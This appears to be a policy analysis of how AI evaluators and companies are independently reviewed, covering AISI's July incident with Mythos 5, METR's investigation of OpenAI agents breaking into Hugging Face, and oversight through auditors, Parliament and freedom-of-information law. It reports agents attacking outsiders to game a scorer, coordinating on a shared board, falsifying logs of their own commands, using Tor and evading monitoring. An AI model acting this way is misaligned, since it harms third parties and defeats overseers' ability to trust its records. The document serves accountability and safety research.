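Kumari describes the October work as a "joint review" by AISI and Anthropic. The two shared and discussed their findings but published separate analyses. Neither analysis is an independent review, because AISI was investigating its own incident and Anthropic its own model. AISI also depends on Anthropic for access to models.

What these sources cover is as much of a problem as who wrote them. Järviniemi and colleagues write that they focus only on how the model's alignment contributed to the incident. They explain in detail why Mythos 5 attacked the maintainer, but not why AISI had given it the chance to do so. Anthropic's figures likewise describe how models behave.

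An outside reviewer would most obviously start with the decision to allow internet access. Anthropic pointed out in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that AISI had given the model access deliberately, whereas a misconfiguration was to blame in Anthropic's own incidents. AISI wrote that open access was standard in its cyber testing and that it already used fine-grained network controls "in all other evaluations", presumably meaning tests outside cyber. AISI had a reason to exempt cyber tests, since real attackers also have internet access, but those are the tests in which an uncontrolled agent could do the most damage.

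A reviewer would want to know who approved that exception, when they last reconsidered it and what they knew at the time. AISI's cheating study was one warning. Another was the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face earlier in July, which METR and Redwood Research later investigated (Greenblatt, 2026). Internal emails and meeting notes could show when AISI's staff learned of that attack and whether they discussed it before 25 July.

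The instructions also deserve scrutiny. They included the line "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work" and encouraged the agent to try different methods. The task description in the agent's summary listed certain machines and networks used for the test as out of scope, but the list didn't exclude the rest of the internet. AISI's researchers are right that leaving somebody off such a list doesn't make them a fair target. A reviewer could still ask who wrote the list and whether anyone had checked it against the decision to allow internet access.

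AISI discovered the activity on 28 July, up to three days after it began on 25 July. Its figure of "within roughly one hour" counts from the discovery. The alert depended on the agent's use of Tor. If the agent had kept to ordinary web traffic, AISI might have found out later, or heard about it from GitHub. A reviewer could run harmless copies of the agents' other traffic through the same monitoring to see what it would have caught, and could ask whether anyone outside AISI had complained before the alert.

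AISI found 10 affected runs among the 122 by combining automated scanning of the transcripts with expert reading. It also searched its past evaluations, and by early August it had scanned about 40,000 transcripts containing close to four million messages, according to iTnews. That is too much to read by hand, so the result depends on how many affected runs the software misses.

A first search for incidents can miss some. Anthropic's first search of its own evaluations covered 141,006 runs and missed one, according to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*. The missed incident turned up in August, while the company was gathering material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It says the first stage flagged 9.2 million of them for review by Claude, which found no further cases of similar or worse severity.

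An outsider could test AISI's search by running the same software on the 10 known cases. Even if it caught all 10, the exact 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate would be about 69% to 100%. The uncertainty would be greater still, because several of those runs are connected and might share the same telltale signs. Reading a random sample of the transcripts the software passed as clean would be a useful second test.

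The outcome of the search of past evaluations also matters for AISI's published results, because any earlier agents that had open internet access could have got their scores by going outside the test. As of 25 November, AISI's blog index contains no separate post on what the search found.

### Where METR's review stands

AISI's latest statement is in the alignment paper, dated November 2026. Järviniemi and colleagues write that AISI is "sharing the transcripts and relevant access with METR" so that METR can conduct an independent review. This is progress since August, when AISI and METR were still discussing the scope, and it makes METR's role as the reviewer clearer.

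As of 25 November, 16 weeks after the announcement, AISI's blog index does not list the review, though it does list AISI's October posts on security and on the model's behaviour. The review's absence does not show that METR or AISI has abandoned it. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so it could still be working on the review, and it could publish the result on its own site instead of AISI's.

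METR's work for Anthropic is separate from the review AISI announced, although both involve Mythos 5. In its September assessment, Anthropic announced an agreement with METR covering the incidents in Anthropic's own cyber evaluations. The assessment left out the AISI incident.

AISI didn't say in its August post or November paper whether METR may interview staff, whether AISI can remove material before publication, or when METR is due to finish. The phrase "relevant access" could cover a lot or very little. With the transcripts and the models, METR could recount the 19 actions, rerun the replays and check the labels Opus 5 assigned. To find out why AISI left internet access open, METR would also need AISI's internal records and access to the people who made the decision.

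## Investigations with inside access: what METR's company reviews show

This section uses METR's reviews of AI companies because nobody appears to have published an inside review of a government evaluator. METR's review of AISI had not appeared by late November 2026. The company reviews show what it takes to carry out and publish such a review.

Two of METR's reviews took place at OpenAI. After hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber test in July 2026, two METR staff investigated with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. METR and Redwood also ran a pilot review at OpenAI that summer. At Anthropic, METR reviewed part of the Risk Report, in which the company assesses the catastrophic risks from its own models.

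### The three reviews compared

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the Hugging Face investigation. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the Anthropic case. METR wrote it as part of a wider study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. The number of staff at Anthropic comes from Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The dates come from a German translation of the wider study, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. A dash marks a detail missing from these accounts.

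| | Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI | Pilot, OpenAI | Risk Report review, Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the scope | OpenAI, with fixed dates and seven questions | – | Anthropic started the process, and the review covers one section of its report |
| Period covered | 26 June to 13 July 2026, almost all of it from 7 July | The work ran from 21 July to 11 August 2026 | Anthropic's models as of 15 July 2026 |
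| Staff | Two from METR, one from Redwood | METR and Redwood | Four from METR, for the wider study |
| Time on site | Six days over three visits | – | 11 weeks (12 August to 29 October), for the wider study |
| Data seen | Over 70,000 messages and files, about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning | – | Private version of the Risk Report, internal test scores and training metrics, staff interviews |
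| Redaction right | Any non-public information except the basic scope and terms | METR could not disclose redactions or their importance | Any non-public information, but METR could disclose redactions and their importance |
| Published | A detailed report | A summary of a 61-page internal report | The review, and the wider study without most of its key evidence |

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit at the end of July. In their first private report, the investigators questioned how OpenAI had put its datasets together, and the company then invited them back for two days in early August. In their second report, they pointed out that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI gave them a fuller set of transcripts on a third visit in mid-August.

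The extra visits changed what the investigators understood. The agents had communicated through a shared message board, where the word "PHASEONE" kept appearing. The investigators thought it meant a project phase until the third visit, when they learned that it was an agent's name. That agent was a main organiser and sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. A report published after the first visit could easily have missed that agent's role.

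Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many of them had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the benchmark. Within hours they worked out how to produce the right answers anyway, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. They looked for a way around this check, which led them to Hugging Face to try to find out how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI was not using such a check.

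This explanation depended on reading the agents' reasoning. A log of the break-in would show what the agents took, but not that most of them were looking for information about the scorer more than for the answers.

The investigation did not confirm or correct OpenAI's own report on the incident. OpenAI had excluded that from the scope, and the investigators didn't see the company's report before publication. Agreement between the two reports is also weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI drew partly on the investigation for its report, and Wijk and colleagues took some technical details of the attack from timelines by OpenAI and Hugging Face.

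Readers can check a little of the investigators' work. The published table of message types lists 70,288 categorised messages and 5,161 files for the main week, which fits the headline figure of "over 70,000". It also lists 75,169 entries that the investigators couldn't categorise, most of which they suspect are file fragments.

The investigators also found that some agents had looked for ways to falsify their own records. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had made it look as if it ran a different command from the one it actually ran. All the falsification they saw was small in scale, but a reviewer who wants to know what an agent did should still compare its transcript with records the agent couldn't alter, such as network logs.

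The report leaves open some questions that OpenAI might be able to answer. For example, many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. The investigators think an outside process shut them down, but they don't know what it was or why it did so. They also didn't examine how OpenAI had investigated the incident or what it planned to change. The report therefore explains the agents' conduct in far more detail than the company's. The same imbalance is the main gap in AISI's study of its own July incident.

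### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had already reviewed the corresponding section of Anthropic's previous Risk Report, from February 2026. In that section, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little catastrophic risk through automating research and development. METR (2026) replied in May that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR published an original and an updated version of its review, with an appendix on the differences.

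In its review of the August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's "early warning threshold" for automated research.

A company can be right that a model is safe enough and still misjudge whether the model has triggered one of the company's own rules. The rule had also changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report, so any comparison of METR's two reviews has to allow for the update.

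The wider study went beyond the Risk Report. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Staff who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

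The staff could still be right despite the gap between 1.9 and 12, because someone can finish their own tasks much faster while the company as a whole waits for computing power or test results. But the gap shows why a reviewer should compare what staff say with other evidence. The 1.9 also depends on Anthropic's data. METR used the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes scores for unreleased models, so outsiders can't recalculate it.

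Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also wrote that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He said Anthropic made the redactions because the evidence was commercially sensitive and because publishing what drives the acceleration would help other developers go faster too.

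The second reason has some merit, because if METR is right that rapid acceleration is dangerous, a detailed public account of how to achieve it could increase the danger. But the same argument would justify removing almost any evidence on this subject, and it also suits Anthropic's commercial interests. Readers can't judge how far the redactions went beyond what safety required.

METR also reviewed the misalignment section of the August Risk Report, with much less access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal version of the document. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review but removed nothing. The November study had better formal terms but lost most of its best evidence to redactions, probably because its team had seen far more that Anthropic wanted to keep secret.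 A count of redactions is therefore a poor measure of how open a company has been.

### The right to say what is missing

METR set out its current approach to risk assessment on 14 October 2026. Under the publication terms for the November reviews, the company under review may remove non-public information, but METR may tell readers about the removals and whether any finding depends significantly on what is missing. METR used this right in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) to state that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

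Suppose a reviewer concludes that an evaluator's search for past incidents was thorough, and the evaluator then deletes from the report a test in which the search software missed four of ten known cases. Without the right, readers would have no reason to doubt the report. The right at least lets them learn that the verdict on the search rests on hidden evidence, so they can ask for an explanation.

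After the pilot review at OpenAI, METR and Redwood described the weaknesses identified there in a 61-page internal report, but the public got only a summary. METR had no right to disclose whether OpenAI had removed anything from the summary or whether the conclusions depended on the removed material. OpenAI had reason to keep details of the weaknesses private, since someone might exploit them, but that reason doesn't apply to disclosing whether anything was redacted.

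Earlier terms gave METR limited freedom. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, any participant could withdraw partway through. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it acknowledged was subjective. Some interesting supporting details were redacted without notice.

In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI agreed at the start that METR and Redwood could describe the scope and terms in general. The investigators' private report quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 of these quotations in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. According to the first page, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. This is a good model for reviews of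 transcripts, because a marked paraphrase still gives readers the substance.

Anthropic went further in October by giving six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings and can require only narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

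Only some reviewers at Anthropic get these terms. The company is setting up three tiers of access, and reviewers in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Reuters also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. The blogger thezvi examined the agreements in detail in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Under the agreement with Apollo Research, an AI testing organisation, OpenAI can ask for confidential material to be removed, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm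 something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

That rule protects a company from gossip and misunderstanding, but it also makes it harder to publish something that only one worried employee knows. In its October proposals, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, let reviewers publish in good time, and be open about limits on access.

### What a root-cause investigation would need

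The Hugging Face investigation was mostly an account of what happened. METR has since proposed fuller investigations that would establish why AI agents misbehave, with access to models, transcripts, staff and training data.

According to The Decoder, investigators would put the models in similar situations to see whether they misbehave again. They would also use AI classifiers to search the training data, for example to find out how often similar incidents happened during training.

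The most demanding part is an ablation test, in which researchers remove part of the training data, train the model again and see whether the behaviour changes. AISI's researchers suspected that training had rewarded Mythos 5 for finishing tasks even by false reasoning, and an ablation test could check this. If a version trained without those rewards did not attack outsiders, that would be strong evidence for their suspicion.

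An ablation test could be very expensive because it may mean repeating much of a large training run. METR accepts that narrower investigations can come first, so that the public gets the basic facts sooner. The six days at OpenAI fit that description.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, defines four AI Assurance Levels that can be used to label such differences in depth. The lowest covers audits of particular systems over a limited time, and the highest would require continuous verification that could hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. The levels describe how much confidence an audit can justify, not how well the company did. An audit at the lowest level can still uncover a serious problem, but a clean result from it justifies much less confidence than one from the highest level.

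None of the METR reviews comes near the highest level. The Hugging Face investigators depended on OpenAI for their data, and they learned of important gaps partly because OpenAI was willing to answer questions about them. The Anthropic study lasted much longer and drew on many more sources, which would make deception harder, but it was still temporary and its evidence came from the company. Both could be called "independent reviews", so readers would learn more if reviewers also stated the level they had aimed for.

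### Criticisms of the reviews, and METR's answers

Critics object that companies decide what METR examines, and OpenAI's November agreement supports this objection. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards), and it can set its own priorities within that run. But OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed. Thezvi points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed argued that the terms make it easy for the company to hide whatever it wants.

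METR has responded by stating in its reports what a company excluded and by treating limited access as a first step. Wijk and colleagues praised OpenAI for setting an excellent precedent by bringing outsiders in while its own investigation was still running. I think that is fair for an emergency, when facts within weeks are more useful than a complete account a year later. That argument is weaker for the November agreement, because OpenAI had two months to negotiate it after its chief executive promised employee-level access.

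The teams are also very small. Three people on site for six days would have had about eight minutes for each of the 1,300 extremely long transcripts, even if they worked ten hours a day and did nothing else. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

How much an AI reader's errors matter depends on how common the behaviour is. Suppose, with invented error rates, that the AI reader misses 10% of real cases and wrongly flags 5% of the other transcripts. If 700 of 1,300 agents took part in something, it would flag 660. If only 13 did, it would flag about 76, nearly six times too many. Findings about common behaviour can therefore be roughly right despite many misreadings, but counts of rare behaviour need a person to check each case.

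The investigators took some precautions of this kind. They merged two categories, attempts to trick the scorer and attempts to tamper with logs, because their classifier was especially bad at distinguishing them. They also published their doubts about the data alongside the figures.

The hardest criticism to answer is that METR depends on the companies' goodwill. Mother Jones contrasts METR with bank examiners, who work to much stricter standards of independence. METR takes no payment from the companies for these assessments, though it accepted about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models for the Hugging Face investigation. METR used the credits for experiments, so they are less of a concern than its need for OpenAI to invite it back.

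Wijk and colleagues were unusually frank about this pressure. They worried that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and wrote that this worry had affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive claims, but readers can't tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher.

Cotra (2026), who works for METR but writes in her own name, makes a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argues that talk of "auditing" is premature, because the science of these risks is young and companies don't make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify. An auditor's verdict is therefore mostly a judgement, and other experts need to see the evidence behind it. According to the translation on uncutnews.ch, METR conceded that its own November study required the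 public to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal.

Her objection applies in full to a statement that a model's overall risk is acceptable, but less strongly to government evaluations of capabilities. "This model finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts" is a specific claim, and a reviewer with the transcripts can confirm or correct it.

### Terms that could carry over to a government evaluator

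AISI or CAISI could adopt METR's rule on disclosing redactions almost unchanged. Officials sometimes can't confirm that a piece of information exists, but a general statement such as "AISI removed material from this section, and our second conclusion depends on it" would usually be safe. The table of evidence that a reviewer could and couldn't discuss would also work if the entries for the most sensitive items stayed vague.

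A government evaluator could also give up any veto over publication, since the need for secrecy can justify cutting a passage but not suppressing a whole review. A department might still resist, because a critical report on a public body can embarrass ministers in a way that a report on a company doesn't.

Anthropic removed evidence because competitors could use it, a reason that mostly doesn't apply to AISI, which has no competitors. AISI could cite security to withhold details of its tests or network defences, but it would be much harder to justify hiding who approved open internet access in July.

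The developers' secrets are different because AISI holds them in confidence. A review of the July runs might need consent from both Anthropic and OpenAI, and either could reasonably object to the reviewer showing its model's reasoning to the other. The reviewer should be free to state whether AISI or a developer asked for each redaction. Otherwise AISI could blame a company's confidentiality for its own embarrassing gaps, and readers couldn't tell.

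Employee-like access could partly carry over to AISI. Reviewers who read the most sensitive material might need security clearance, which takes time and rules some people out. METR's staff could examine ordinary transcripts and minutes on AISI's premises while cleared reviewers handled the rest. Cleared reviewers may also know things they can never publish, so it would help to give the full text to somebody with the authority to see it. Parliament has already asked for an unredacted METR report.

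Reviews of AISI should also use private interviews, but they should not adopt Apollo's rule that the employer must confirm each employee's statement before publication. Minutes may not record why AISI's staff accepted a risk, so the people involved may be the only source. The rule would give the reviewed body a partial veto over the evidence most likely to embarrass it.

Parts of METR's root-cause proposal can't be used in reviews of government evaluations, because AISI and CAISI can't inspect developers' training data or retrain a model without some of it. A reviewer could learn from AISI's records why Mythos 5 had internet access, but would have to go to Anthropic to find out why the model used that access to attack people.

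## Legislatures, auditors and rules on official information

METR can review an organization only if invited. Parliaments and public auditors have powers to obtain documents from AISI and CAISI, which are parts of government. But no parliament or auditor appears to have checked the findings of an AISI or CAISI evaluation. Their published work on AI is mostly about how departments use it or how companies build it.

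### What British auditors and MPs have examined

The National Audit Office (NAO) audits the accounts of British government departments and studies whether they spend money well. In July 2026 it published its audit of the science department's accounts, according to its *Science and innovation* page. AISI is a directorate of that department, so the accounts should include its spending. An audit of accounts checks whether spending was recorded correctly and does not assess the quality of the tests the money paid for.

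The National Audit Office's (NAO's) value-for-money studies are more thorough, but none it had planned by mid-November was about AISI. The closest item in its *Work in progress* list is "AI and productivity in government", due in summer 2027. *The NAO's AI Strategy* (2026) describes informing trust in the use of AI in public services as central to the office's future role. That focus makes it easy to overlook AISI, which tests models that companies build.

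The Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who follow up the NAO's work, has also published a critical report on AI inside government, but such reports can take a long time to change anything. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026) summarises an update in which the science department's top official pushed back the dates for five of the committee's recommendations, citing tight resources and reorganisation.

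Other MPs have asked more about the companies than about AISI. The House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) is a letter of 4 September from Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. She asked what the government had concluded from the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and whether it was confident in developers' testing. She did not ask about AISI's own July incident, although AISI had published its account of it a month earlier.

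The same letter shows that MPs can ask good questions about independence. Onwurah asked how Matt Clifford could chair ARIA, a public research funder, while taking a lobbying role at Anthropic. She also asked what conflict-of-interest assessment the government had made and whether some conflicts are too serious to manage through recusal. A committee could ask AISI the same questions about its staff and reviewers without technical knowledge of tests such as cyber ranges.

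Ministers don't always answer MPs' questions. In January 2026, an MP asked whether AISI had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). MPs can't tell which reports are missing unless they know which models AISI has tested.

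When parliamentarians do cite AISI's findings, they usually do so to support an argument about something else. In a House of Lords exchange in June, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, one peer pointed out that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of two Anthropic models and that Anthropic had released a model anyway. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham read MPs parts of a letter from AISI. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that AISI concluded in the letter that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though AISI was "highly uncertain".

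Burnham then proposed four international guardrails, listed in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. One would let independent experts check how developers manage risks, but none provides for a check on AISI. The same statement gives AISI the job of publishing new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting. I think an institute with that much influence over policy needs outside scrutiny more than it did when it was a small research team.

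### The letter of 27 November

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has gone furthest in asking for the evidence behind a review, although that review was of a company. Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*, reports that the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, on 27 November. Anthropic had removed most of the key evidence from METR's report on how far AI is speeding up the company's research, and Byrne asked for the complete version by Friday 4 December.

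Accounts of the letter differ on one point. According to Faisal, Anthropic could either hand over the report or explain each redaction. According to Le Fil IA's *Le Parlement britannique exige la version non expurgée du rapport de sécurité* (2026), an AI-written French summary of an article in The Decoder, Byrne asked for both. Under Faisal's version, Anthropic could keep every redaction as long as it gave reasons.

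A letter from a committee chair is a request, although headlines described this one as a demand from Parliament. Commons committees also have a formal power to "send for persons, papers and records", which they can use against private companies, but enforcement is weak. The House hasn't imprisoned anyone for defying it in more than a century, and papers held in California are hard to obtain from Westminster. The main penalty is bad publicity, which could be enough to make a company comply if it is preparing to sell shares, as Anthropic was.

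According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic made the redactions to protect commercial secrets and to avoid helping others go faster. Both reasons are much weaker for a committee, which can read the papers in private, so competitors would learn nothing unless someone leaked them. The committee would need help to understand the papers, but it can appoint specialist advisers.

The committee's formal power over AISI is weaker in one respect, because a select committee can't itself order papers from a department headed by a secretary of state. If the department refuses a request, the whole House has to order the papers by passing a motion called a humble address. MPs did this in November 2017 to obtain the government's analyses of how Brexit would affect different industries. A government with a secure majority can usually defeat such a motion.

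Legislators get answers faster from hearings than from disputes over papers, but the answers are harder to test. The same committee invited OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to give evidence on 13 October, partly on whether independent testing should be compulsory, according to LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns*. LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* reports that, at the hearing, an OpenAI executive cited the cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra as proof that the company takes safety seriously, and Anthropic's representative said of its released models, "we think they are safe". MPs can quote such claims back later but cannot check them on the day.

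### What Congress and American auditors have examined

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, doesn't appear to have reviewed CAISI. Its recent work on AI concerns the government's own use of the technology. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (September 2025) counted 94 AI-related requirements in federal laws, orders and guidance. A July 2025 report with the same main title found that AI uses at 11 agencies had nearly doubled in a year, from 571 to 1,110.

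The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) is closer to CAISI because it audits the department CAISI belongs to. Commerce OIG's *Office of Audit and Evaluation FY 2026 Work Plan* (2026) lists 23 projects. The two specific to NIST concern manufacturing grants and payments to chip makers. Commerce OIG also named AI among the department's main challenges for the year, but it was referring to the department's own use of AI. Its concern about NIST was run-down buildings. None of the newest reports Commerce OIG listed in early November was about CAISI either.

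The inspector general audits technical programmes. Smith (2026), in *Commerce OIG Calls for Changes to NIST Vulnerability Database Management*, describes an audit of NIST's public catalogue of known software flaws. The auditors reviewed the catalogue's management and found a growing backlog and gaps in planning and coordination. In a similar review of CAISI, auditors might ask why reports stopped appearing or how the centre manages without a permanent director. According to its work plan, the inspector general's office considers requests from Congress and expects to add projects during the year, so a member could request such a review.

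NIST also has an outside advisory committee, which received a briefing on CAISI's tests in March. The slides, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), list the types of evaluation, including "rapid-fire" tests of Chinese models. A briefing like this lets advisers question the programme, but they would need far more than slides to check a score.

Representative Ro Khanna asked in August why CAISI's results were no longer being published, but members of Congress have directed most of their detailed questions at OpenAI. Senator Josh Hawley sent the company 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

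In a letter of 9 September (U.S. Senate, 2026), Senator Richard Blumenthal asked OpenAI whether it had restricted any information for METR and Redwood's investigation. Legislators are well placed to ask this, because a reviewer who wants to be invited back may not complain loudly about missing data. They could reasonably ask AISI the same question once METR's review of the July incident appears.

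METR's proposals also focus on companies. After the Hugging Face attack, it reported 44 cases in which large developers' agents had defied their users' wishes, escaped from a test or fabricated results. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. A law based on these proposals could easily leave out AISI, whose agents behaved in much the same way in July, unless it covered everyone who runs powerful agents.

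### American rules on correction and peer review

Some rules apply even if no one in Congress takes an interest. The Information Quality Act of 2000 required the White House budget office to write information-quality guidelines for federal agencies. It also required each agency to set up a way for affected people to request corrections. CAISI is part of NIST, a federal agency, so its published evaluations should fall under the law.

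The guidelines set a higher standard for "influential" scientific information, meaning information with a clear and substantial effect on important public policies or private decisions. Agencies must disclose enough about data and methods for a qualified outsider to reproduce such results within an acceptable margin. If secrecy or confidentiality prevents this, the agency must run especially rigorous checks of its own and state what they were. CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek trails the US frontier by eight months could reasonably be classed as influential, but NIST would decide.

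A correction request works best on a specific, checkable mistake. The matching maths results for Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in CAISI's July table might be such a mistake. A company choosing between the models, or anyone else affected by the figures, could ask NIST to check the table against its records. A complaint that abstract reasoning got too much weight would probably fail, because CAISI could defend the weighting as a reasonable choice of method.

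The weakness is that the agency judges its own work, even when a requester appeals. In *Salt Institute v. Leavitt* (2006), a federal appeals court held that the law gives nobody a legal right to accurate information. The guidelines also exclude press releases, which may exempt the Commerce Secretary's claim that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind". They cover only information that an agency has released, so they offer no remedy when CAISI stops publishing.

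The budget office's peer-review bulletin, issued in December 2004, comes closer to requiring an independent check. It directs agencies to have experts review influential scientific information before publication. The reviewers may work for the same agency but can't have helped produce the draft. For the most consequential or controversial assessments, reviewers should normally come from outside the agency, which must publish their report and its own response.

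CAISI could probably avoid the bulletin. It exempts information on national security or foreign affairs when review would interfere with secrecy or promptness, and tests of Chinese models' hacking skills touch on both subjects. Promptness is a fair concern, because AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 a week after the model's release, and a formal review could have delayed it until it was no longer useful. But reviews could still take place after publication. CAISI has used the same statistical method in several reports, so experts could review the method once, without a tight deadline, and every later report that used it would benefit.

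### British guidance on analysis

Britain's nearest equivalent is the Aqua Book, the government's guidance on producing reliable analysis. The Treasury published it in 2015, after mistakes in the transport department's calculations had forced ministers to cancel the award of a major rail franchise. Under the guidance, someone other than the analyst should take responsibility for checking the work, and there should be more checking when more depends on the result.

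The Aqua Book distinguishes verification, which is checking whether an analysis is free of errors and does what its designers intended, from validation, which is checking whether it suits the question. Reviewers of a hacking evaluation would verify it by recounting the tasks the model solved and validate it by asking whether those tasks measure real hacking skill.

AISI's reports inform ministers' decisions, so the guidance plausibly covers them. But it gives outsiders no right to demand a check, and the person who signs off the analysis can work in the same department. An outside reviewer could use it mainly as a checklist, asking AISI who had assured a given report and what they had tested. A clear answer would be useful even if a colleague had done the assurance.

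### Freedom of information

Anyone can ask a public body in either country for documents it holds, without being an expert or a citizen. The basic deadline in both countries is 20 working days. The laws cover only existing documents, so nobody can use them to make AISI rerun a test. They don't cover METR or Anthropic, which aren't public bodies.

Some released documents show how governments deal with developers. Tech.eu's *Anthropic met UK tech secretary every month in Q1* (2025) drew on redacted records the British government released under the Freedom of Information Act. At one meeting, the technology secretary explained to Anthropic why AISI was changing its name. Records like these can help someone judge AISI's independence, but not whether an evaluation score is right.

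IAPP mentions a US Freedom of Information Act request for the government's unpublished framework for testing AI models. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that organisations from the left and right had also asked for the framework in an open letter. The framework concerns the rules for future tests, so someone who wanted to check a past result would have to ask for the data behind it.

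The American exemption for classified material may be less of an obstacle than it sounds. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page assigns the centre to lead "unclassified evaluations", so many of its records should be unclassified. The exemption for confidential business information is a bigger obstacle. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2019, it generally covers commercial information that a company keeps private and gives to the government under a promise of privacy. Much of what a developer shares about an unreleased model would qualify.

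That exemption covers information that came from outside the government. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro itself, on its own cloud servers, and the model's weights are public, so a request for the list of tasks that V4 Pro solved on the public benchmarks would have a decent chance of succeeding. The agency must also release whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, so keeping the private test PortBench secret does not justify withholding the rest. If the agency refuses a request, the requester can go to court.

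The British law has several exemptions that could apply to AISI:

- National security and commercial interests are separate exemptions, and both are subject to a public interest test. The department has to weigh the harm from release against the benefit.
- Information that a company gave in confidence is exempt if the company could successfully sue over its release.
- Information from the intelligence agencies, or about them, is exempt without any such weighing. That could cover parts of a cyber test in which GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, had a role.

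A department can also refuse a request if finding and extracting the information would take more than about 24 hours of staff time, so it is much better to request a small table than all transcripts. Good requests would include the step counts for AISI's 20 runs of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, and the agreement between AISI and METR, which should show what METR may examine and who can remove material from its review.

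A requester can appeal to the Information Commissioner, who can look at the withheld documents and order their release. The Commissioner rules on whether the department may keep them secret, but does not check whether the model really finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

### Legal powers and technical skill

Auditors have the strongest rights of access. The NAO has a statutory right to see the documents it reasonably needs from a department, and GAO and the inspectors general have similar rights in the US. Such access could avoid a problem that METR faces, because a department holds AISI's documents about its tests, even if they contain a developer's secrets.

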